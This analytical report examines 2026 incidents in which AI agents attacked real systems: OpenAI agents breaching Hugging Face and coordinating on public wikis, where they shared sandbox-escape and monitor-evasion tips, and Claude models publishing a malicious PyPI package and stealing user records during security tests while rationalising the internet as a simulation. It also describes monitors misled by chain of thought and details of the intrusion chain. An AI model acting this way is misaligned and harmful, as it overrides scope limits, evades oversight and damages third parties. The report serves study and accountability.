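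OpenAI's page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, says the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI now attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies that went against what OpenAI wanted from them.

### How far to trust the investigation

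The independent investigators had six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had a selection of about 80 transcripts, and later about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some of these overlapped with the earlier set.

The larger collection seems close to complete. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and found the likely author of 99. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity between 7 and 13 July, since many transcripts were missing small parts.

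But they could not query the internal model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They therefore couldn't use resampling to test whether an agent would still have joined the attack if it had read something different. They had to rely on the agents' written reasoning, which is weaker evidence.

OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could publish. It allowed 30 direct quotations from agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others, and it removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also say that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their wording decisions.

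The largest weakness is that an AI model did most of the reading. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, far too much for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents and checked selected passages themselves. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It once described an agent's attempt to disguise a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

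If Sol was too lenient with the agents, the evidence that they knew they were out of scope is still fairly reliable, because leniency would tend to make Sol understate it. The finding that they rarely tried to deceive humans is less reliable. The counts of motives depend heavily on Sol's judgement, so the 60% and 30% figures are rough. The findings on the scale of the damage rest on different evidence, mainly technical records from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

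The investigation also left out several large questions, including how training produced this behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the May message boards and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

### Traces on other websites

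Outside researchers soon found signs of similar behaviour elsewhere. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale collective reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, were using DSEwiki, a little-used German wiki about programming, as a message board. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, credits them with the first report.

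Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over about two months. The agents chose their own names, so the number of agents may differ from the number of names. They shared test answers, along with tips for getting round their sandboxes and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

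These agents had permission to use the web, so they did not have to escape to reach the wiki. Ars Technica thought they were probably taking a test of hacking ability, while Willison describes a test of web research. The later discoveries support Willison. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. They also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Some collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to download crime statistics from an FBI site. This bypassed a limit on automated access, but the statistics were public.

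Counts of the sites vary by source. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that each found more than 10, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports at least 14 from a group of volunteers. One volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and phrases the agents used. This is a sensible way to find candidate sites, but it could also pick up unrelated agents or people copying them. Unlike Wijk and colleagues, the volunteers had no transcripts to check their findings against.

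OpenAI had not told the public about the wiki. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports that, according to the researchers, OpenAI employees visited it repeatedly after the agents started posting. If so, somebody at the company may have known about it months before the public did. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the matter.

Reuters reports that the behaviour on these sites did not amount to hacking, and nothing on them was as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face. The sites are still useful evidence about what caused the break-in. The agents that used them also built message boards that nobody had approved, even though they had internet access and seem to have been working on ordinary research tasks. Agents can therefore start working together without permission outside a hacking test or a sealed sandbox, although both may have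 helped turn that cooperation into an attack at Hugging Face.

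## Belief: whether Claude took the real internet for a simulation

Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that it was outside the scope of their task. In 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, but all four treated their targets as part of the exercise. Two of them wrote that the internet itself was a simulation.

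It matters whether Claude believed the real internet was a simulation. Suppose a trainee locksmith has to break into a mock house on a training ground, but drills the lock of a family's home next door. If the trainee mistook the home for part of the course, better signs would prevent the next mistake, but signs won't help if the trainee knew a family lived there, which is much worse. A trainee might also notice toys in the garden, decide that the instructors put them there to make the course realistic, and keep drilling.

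Here, an agent believes something if it treats it as true when choosing what to do. This doesn't require consciousness. A model can write "this is a simulation" without relying on that claim, or rely on it for bad reasons, so its written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of what it believed.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic had given each model a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional scenario. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Each run involved a single agent and lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had switched off the filters that block dangerous security work in its public models.

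In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read in a document that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

The agent needed an email address to register with PyPI, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. More than a thousand actions after making its plan, it had found a disposable email service that PyPI did not block, and it published the package. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware.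 One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the company's live database. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote that the website and its users were real, assumed that the company was in scope, and attacked. It downloaded users' records and chat histories and deleted an account. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company less aggressively in three other runs.

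An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. While searching for the target, the model reached the internet and tested whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It assumed that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one of them. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

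The earliest incident, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised the task was impossible, and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times, but also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its token budget ran out.

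### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered all the incidents except the one involving Opus 4.6, which the company had not yet found. It said the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. The company considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models' inclinations.

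That explanation does not fit Opus 4.7, which, as the same post acknowledged, had recognised that its target was real. It also fits poorly with Mythos 5's reasoning early in the run, when the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two problems with the models in addition to the security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had not yet worked out how much the models knew.

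In the full assessment, which followed on 9 September, Anthropic said that the models had shown "biased reasoning", by interpreting evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and "recklessness", by continuing with the task even when this could cause harm. It also said that its July claims about Claude's beliefs, which it had drawn from the chain of thought, were too strong to rest only on what Claude said it believed.

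The July post also presented the behaviour of the internal model, the newest of the three, as somewhat encouraging because it stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic later restarted that model from where it had stopped and let it take up to ten actions. It stopped again in only 5.5% of the reruns. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions (1 - 0.945^10). But the chances may not be independent, because a model that has found a reason to dismiss one warning may dismiss the next for the same reason.

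Some press coverage kept closer to the July explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents mainly as a failure in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all the exercises. This explains well how the agents reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 went on calling it a simulation for well over a thousand actions. The same article describes that belief as a false premise that the model "defended against contrary evidence".

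### What the models wrote

Anthropic first examined the chain of thought. In Mythos 5's transcript, the agent described what it had just seen as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in 27%. It clearly called what it had seen real in only three cases, about 1%.

One of these came just after the agent settled on its plan. It noticed that PyPI's registration page had bot protection, which "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people's software, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to the July post, it gave two reasons. It did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities, although they were genuine, and the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.

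These are poor reasons, but the model may still have sincerely believed its conclusion. In the transcript, it was right to ask whether it was on the real internet, but it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

The written reasoning also persuaded another model. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for dangerous behaviour, over the Mythos 5 transcript, and the system flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about half. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the attackers' point of view when it read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

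Only Mythos 5 and the internal model relied on the belief that they were in a simulation. The Opus 4.6 version never mentioned a simulation. It described its targets as connected with the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and considered that they might belong to somebody unrelated in 1%. Opus 4.7 explicitly described its target as real. In half the incidents, therefore, the important belief was about permission rather than simulation.

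### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could tell the real internet from a fake one, which matters because its mistake would be easy to excuse if it couldn't. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of the agent's actions one at a time, without the earlier history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system, so the model could recognise the evidence.

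Comparing this 79% with the 1% in the transcript exaggerates the bias, though. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the 1% counts remarks the agent made without being asked. The copies also didn't see the original prompt, which gave the agent a reason to expect a simulation, and taking that into account isn't in itself a bias.

Such an expectation can excuse the agent only up to a point. Suppose the prompt makes it 99% sure at the start that it is in a simulation, and each sign of the real internet is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds in favour of a simulation start at 99 to 1 and halve with each sign, so the real internet becomes more likely at the seventh sign. The agent took almost 1,900 actions, and the prompt can't justify reading all of their results the same way.

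This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. The internal model's theory was that somebody had built a perfect copy of the internet, in which case all the signs would appear together and none would be evidence against the theory. But a theory that fits any evidence needs to be plausible to begin with, and it is hard to see why anybody would copy the entire internet for a capture-the-flag exercise.

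The comparison is fairer for the internal model, because Anthropic used the period when that agent was deliberately trying to work out where it was, on which it spent roughly 50,000 tokens. In its reasoning, the agent treated 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. A separate copy judged 66% to be real. Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation, such as the absence of a well-known public file store and replies that arrived implausibly fast.

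When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion, that it was in a simulation, in 75% of the reruns.

### Asking the models what they thought

Anthropic also paused the transcripts at various points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when Mythos 5 published the package.

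Anthropic thinks the early answers suggest that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. They are evidence that it could see the danger at that point. But nobody had asked the original agent about real people, and the question itself might prompt a thought that the agent would not otherwise have had.

Later answers varied for reasons that had little to do with the internet. The harness twice replaced the agent's long history with a summary. After the second replacement, acknowledgements of a possible real-world effect rose from almost zero to around 40%, then settled near 30%. A settled belief shouldn't depend so much on how the conversation was summarised.

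The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13% when asked normally). This is some evidence that it held back its doubts when people would read them, but nearly three quarters of the private answers still didn't acknowledge any harm. The model acknowledged harm slightly less often straight after dangerous actions than after harmless ones (13% against 17%), but this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

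Challenging the model was more revealing. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In 56% of such exchanges, the model withdrew its admission that the target might be real and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. The question gave it no new evidence about whether the internet was real, only a reason why the admission was inconvenient. Of the results from the follow-up questions, this one best supports the charge of biased reasoning.

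Some other questions pushed the model towards a particular answer. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the company's system. Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that the permission did not. After Anthropic described the internal model's bias to it, that model at least partly admitted the bias in every answer. Language models often agree with a criticism that a user puts to them, so these admissions show that the models could follow the argument but are weak evidence of what they had believed earlier.

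### Changing the evidence

Resampling doesn't depend on a model's statements about itself. Anthropic used it to count how often the models continued the attack after the evidence had changed.

The researchers reran Mythos 5 from two points: action 58, when the agent was still exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. They added details that made the surrounding systems look more real or more fake, such as information about a website's security certificate. When they added signs of the real internet at action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

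Anthropic then added a line to the output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these reruns, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

The table compares this with the other two models Anthropic tested in depth. For the internal model, the starting point is when it originally backed off.

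| Model | What Anthropic changed | Reruns in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, at action 67 | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | Added a line saying that the host was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added a record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| | Added a banner forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
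| | Added a firm note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | Made the company look fictional | 100% |
| | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | 0% |

Opus 4.7's results fit what it had written. It already thought the company was real, so more proof of that made no difference. Signs that it lacked permission did make a difference, and it had rarely thought about permission on its own. Only 1.5% of reruns of the important moments showed it questioning who owned the system or whether it was allowed to attack.

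The internal model's behaviour also followed its stated view of the world. That result needs some caution, because Anthropic had put words into the model's own reasoning, and models tend to stay consistent with what they seem to have already written. Even a neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%. But the opening's content clearly mattered too, since a false opening that called the internet simulated lowered the rate to zero.

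In another test, Anthropic told the internal model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. Its search for another target seems to have depended heavily on having no way to quit. The Opus 4.6 version, which had a way to quit that didn't work, behaved the same way.

### Whether Mythos 5's belief made any difference

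Mythos 5 is the hard case. Anthropic writes that "the actions it took were consistent with the model knowing" that it was on the real internet. There are several problems with the stronger argument that the model's talk of a simulation was either insincere or irrelevant because new evidence changed what it wrote but not what it did.

The reruns from action 58, half of the experiment, can't support this claim. The agent had not yet done anything harmful at that point, so even a careful agent that realised it was on the real internet might have kept looking around. Only the reruns from action 67 test whether the model would hold back from an attack.

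It's also doubtful that the added signs convinced the model. Anthropic asked some of the restarted agents whether their actions might affect real people or systems. Across both starting points, 17% of the answers acknowledged this after the signs of a real internet were added, compared with 10% when nothing was changed, and the margins of error overlap. An agent can evidently mention that a target may be real without concluding that it is. One wrote that it was looking at the real package index "or a very complete simulation" and then proceeded. If the edits mostly produced remarks like this, the experiment was a weak test of what the model would do if it believed its target was real.

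Imagine a model that goes ahead whenever it thinks a simulation is more likely than not. Signs of the real internet might lower its confidence in a simulation from 95% to 70%. It would then write that the target might be real, and carry on. A plain statement that the host is real might lower its confidence to 2%, and it would stop. Mythos 5 behaved in roughly this way. The imaginary model is sincere throughout, but it is reckless in the ordinary sense of the word, because it will publish malware with a 30% chance of hitting real people.

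The model's response to the plain statement also counts against the idea that its belief was irrelevant. An agent that knew it was attacking real systems and didn't care would have had no reason to stop when told they were real. In some reruns, the model then searched for a simulated place to upload the package, which suggests that it used the statement as information about the host, rather than obeying it as a warning from its operators without changing its mind.

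Another explanation fits almost as well. The model may have been pursuing the flag and using the idea of a simulation as an excuse. If so, it would stop once a plain statement removed that excuse. The exchange about the "lazy hedge" supports this reading. So does the fact that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although it had hours to do so and the internal model had done it.

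Anthropic's experiments don't clearly show whether the model sincerely mistook the real internet for a simulation or used that claim as an excuse. To separate the two, testers could reverse the incentive by counting the flag only if the agent obtains it over the real internet, then show the agent the same evidence. If the model now concludes that the internet is real, its goal is shaping how it interprets the evidence. If it still calls everything a simulation, the cause is more likely to be the prompt or a general expectation it picked up in training.

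Anthropic also found an effect it calls momentum. It inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the message was the last thing the model had read, the model stopped at once in 90% of the reruns. With three of the model's own turns in between, it stopped in 40%. An agent can apparently continue partly because it has already been continuing. If its actions don't change after it sees new evidence about the internet, the reason may be momentum more than a hidden belief about the facts.

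Anthropic also cites five places where Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of them concerned a harmful step. An agent could reasonably write this whether or not it meant harm, so these remarks add little.

### Readings of the model's internal activity

A model may represent something internally that it never writes down. Anthropic used two tools to look for such representations in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of English. The other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

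Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's paragraph indicated that the environment was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a "simulated Stripe checkout", but according to the paragraph, a real page from Stripe, the payment company, had loaded. The other tool found patterns associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was calling its environment simulated (11.6%) than in comparable text (8.2%).

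Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence, which seems right. The autoencoder can produce false statements. Even when it is accurate, "a real Stripe page" might describe only how the page looks, rather than whether Claude believed it was real. To interpret the 19%, we would want to know how often the autoencoder produces similar statements when a model is working in a convincing simulation.

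The tool also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. Some of the tool's paragraphs described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but this was already clear from the text of the answers. The internal model provides a slightly better comparison. The signs appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. They did not reliably appear in answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped, but ten answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

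### Why a model might expect a simulation

In training, a model practises on huge numbers of tasks with imitation websites and programs. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on these grounds. In one task it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, correctly reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway". Such cases made up about 0.025% of its training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded them.

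Anthropic did not find a single cause of the model's behaviour, but it now thinks that leaving out one kind of training task was a mistake and probably contributed. These tasks were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and it released the one without, which employees found more usable. When it later trained a partly finished Mythos 5 on more tasks of this general kind, the model reasoned with less bias in simulated tests. Newer Claude models also behaved better in a reconstruction of the incident, although not perfectly.

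The prompts contributed too. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false in these tests, and an agent that trusts it has a reason to dismiss every real website it meets as simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" gives the agent no such reason, because it applies whether or not the connection works. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to write limits as instructions of this kind, to say what is in scope, and to check beforehand that each challenge can be solved.

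### Attacks on people the model called real

AISI also investigated its own July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people or organisations.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 again frequently wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

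This is stronger evidence against a simple mistake than the reruns from action 67, because the model itself answered that the victims were real. But a model must consider real people to answer a question about them, and an agent in the middle of a job may not consider them at all. Asking the question immediately before the attack, and leaving the answer in the agent's history, would show whether the agent still attacks after saying the victims are real.

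Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, as it correctly did in their tests. An agent that can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world, and behaves badly whenever it decides it is in a simulation, will sometimes behave badly in the real world. The PyPI incident is an example.

### METR's independent investigation

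Nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI models to classify the answers and actions in its experiments, and its staff could not check every label. It has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient tends to affect both conditions. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its reading of that run.

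In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. It ran for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

METR did publish two other reports on Anthropic that autumn, but neither came from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found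 most informative, which Anthropic removed to protect information that could help competitors.

Further investigation of the incidents could still reveal a good deal. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR could run the models involved as well as read the transcripts, access that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not have. METR could then restart Mythos 5 from the point just before it published the package and try the edits that Anthropic did not.

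## Generalisation: from test networks to real infrastructure

In Anthropic's security tests, Claude treated real companies as parts of an exercise. People who read about such tests can make the opposite mistake and treat a practice network as if it were a real one. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Agents can take over machines in a test network.
2. Real networks resemble the test network in the respects that matter.
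3. So agents could take over machines in real networks.

The replication studies establish the first premise. The second is harder to establish, because what matters depends on the real network and the agent's task there. A test network with no defenders is a good model of a small firm without security staff but a bad model of a bank. An agent that can get into a network may still be unable to stay there unnoticed, return after the owner has removed it, or damage anything physical.

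### How test networks differ from real ones

Britain's science department and its National Cyber Security Centre warn in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real ones. Most of the differences between the two make attacks look easier in tests than they would be on real networks, but some make them look harder.

| Difference | How the test makes an attack look | Why |
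|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses | Too easy | The testers make sure there is a way in. A real network may have none that the agent can find. |
| No defenders | Too easy | Nobody disconnects a machine or changes a password halfway through. |
| Alarms without consequences | Too easy | The agent can try thousands of noisy attacks and lose nothing. |
| Small networks | Either | A large network takes longer to conquer, but it also contains more mistakes, and an intruder may need only one. |
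| Suitable hardware within reach | Too easy for self-replication | A copy of a large model needs powerful graphics processors. An agent that attacks from elsewhere doesn't. |
| Time limits | Too hard | A real attacker can keep going, or come back next month. |
| Safeguards switched off | Too easy for users of public models | Developers often test without the filters that their customers face. |
| Very large budgets | Too easy for ordinary users | Few people can pay for hundreds of agents that run for days. |

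An agent's safeguards and budget depend on who runs it, not on the network it attacks. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July while OpenAI was testing its own agents, some of which it let reason for far longer than its products allow. An ordinary customer could not have repeated the attack.

Safeguards on closed models may not offer protection for long. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on its security tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave out the developer's filters.

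### Simulated corporate and industrial networks

AISI has built two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether agents can carry out a long attack from beginning to end. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network. According to AISI, it has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and an agent needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it can break in from outside.

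The table combines results from AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and two later reports, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A dash means those sources give no figure.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Average steps, corporate network (of 32) | Full takeovers, corporate network | Completed attacks, industrial network |
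|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, barely started the corporate attack, and less than two years later models were finishing it. Some of the smaller differences are less certain than they seem. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the newer Mythos Preview may not be twice as good as the older one on the corporate network.

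The average number of steps completed is also a poor measure of how close an agent came to finishing, because the later steps tend to be harder. In the paper, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, over two thirds, but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours it then thought the whole attack would need.

Giving the agent more computing power, by raising its limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running it. AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off, so its results probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do against these same networks.

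The costs are less certain. An attempt by Opus 4.6 cost about £65, according to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online summary of AISI's findings. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimated the cost of a full takeover by Mythos Preview at around $10,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the £65 attempt completed only about half the steps.

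Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also took over the corporate network in AISI's tests, which supports the comparison. That a second company's model can do this makes the ability less exclusive, but it is no reason to doubt that the ability is real.

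### The missing test against defenders

AISI acknowledges that its test networks have no security team to respond to an attack. According to the paper's list of limitations, quoted in the Hacker News thread, AISI had installed a defensive program, Elastic Defend, but had not set it to block anything. AISI counted the alerts that agents triggered but did not include them in the scores, so an agent that triggered many alerts could score as well as one that triggered none.

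For this reason, AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. AISI announced plans in April and May for tests with active defences, but its test networks still had none in July, and by late October it had not announced results from any such tests. Its published results therefore don't show how well an agent does when somebody is trying to stop it.

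In one respect, AISI came closer to a real system in July 2026, when it had several models look for mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform (a working copy that engineers use for testing). One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data by chaining five separate techniques. AISI reports that finding this route cost less than £150 in tokens and that the whole project cost less than £1,000. Its engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought that a routine review would probably have missed it.

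Nobody had planted that weakness, so the result is better evidence about real networks than another success on a cyber range would be. It still doesn't show that an agent could follow such a route while people were watching for intruders.

### How far exposed credentials got the agents at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face removes several of these doubts, because the servers were in use, the weaknesses were accidental, and the company had security tools and staff. On 27 July, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline of the attack. It is the victim's own account, but it agrees with OpenAI's on most technical points.

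Credentials that Hugging Face users had left on the public web helped the agents get started. OpenAI found that the accounts could publish material on the site, and the agents needed to publish a dataset there. But the credentials did not give access to Hugging Face's own servers. To gain that access, the agents exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains the first flaw. The software checked which web addresses a dataset referred to, but not whether it referred to files on the server itself. A malicious dataset could therefore make the server return its own files, which contained passwords and keys for the live site. The second flaw let a dataset run commands.

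Once they were inside, the agents relied heavily on credentials that they found there:

- An account shared between systems had full administrator rights because somebody had once set it up wrongly.
- With a stolen signing key, the agents could make valid login tokens for themselves whenever they needed one.
- A key to the company's private network let them reach 181 devices, although reaching a device is not the same as controlling it.

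From this, noze concludes that the chain "broke on identities, not on code". That fairly describes how the agents spread, but it understates the flaws that let them in. OpenAI and noze also differ on how much access the shared account gave. While noze says it opened several groups of servers, OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one group and the ability to start a privileged program in another.

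The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that agents can exploit ordinary mistakes in a real network, but weaker evidence about networks whose owners have found and fixed those mistakes. OpenAI writes that the incident shows agents can attack "hardened production environments". Hugging Face's environment was in production, but it's hard to call it hardened because a shared account had administrator rights by accident.

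### Staying undetected

The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and the company's staff shut them out on Monday.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own AI helped uncover the attack. A language model separates real warnings from daily noise in the company's security records, and several of these warnings, combined, revealed the intruders. Sources differ on why this took so long. noze reports that nobody combined the warnings during the attack. The training site TryHackMe writes that the system did combine them but neither raised the alert's priority nor called the staff on duty. TryHackMe's version fits the disclosure better, since one of the company's fixes was to ensure that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

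The agents had made themselves hard to spot in some ways. They sent commands through public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face itself, instead of their own server, which defenders could have blocked. They also used more than a hundred temporary addresses and encrypted their messages. But they were very noisy in other ways. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) relays Hugging Face's observation that the agents' failed attempts vastly outnumbered their successful ones.

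Over that weekend, a real company's alarms hardly hindered the agents, even though noise of this kind should be where test networks most overstate an agent's ability. In a test, an agent can fail thousands of times without consequences.

The security company Elastic, which makes the defensive program that AISI installed, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. It may be right, but Hugging Face's tools had also flagged some activity. Even if a rule recognises a technique after the event, that doesn't show that anyone would have acted on the warning at the time.

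None of this shows whether agents can stay hidden when they try. A fairer test would give an agent a reason to avoid detection, for example by ending its run as soon as a defender identifies it.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

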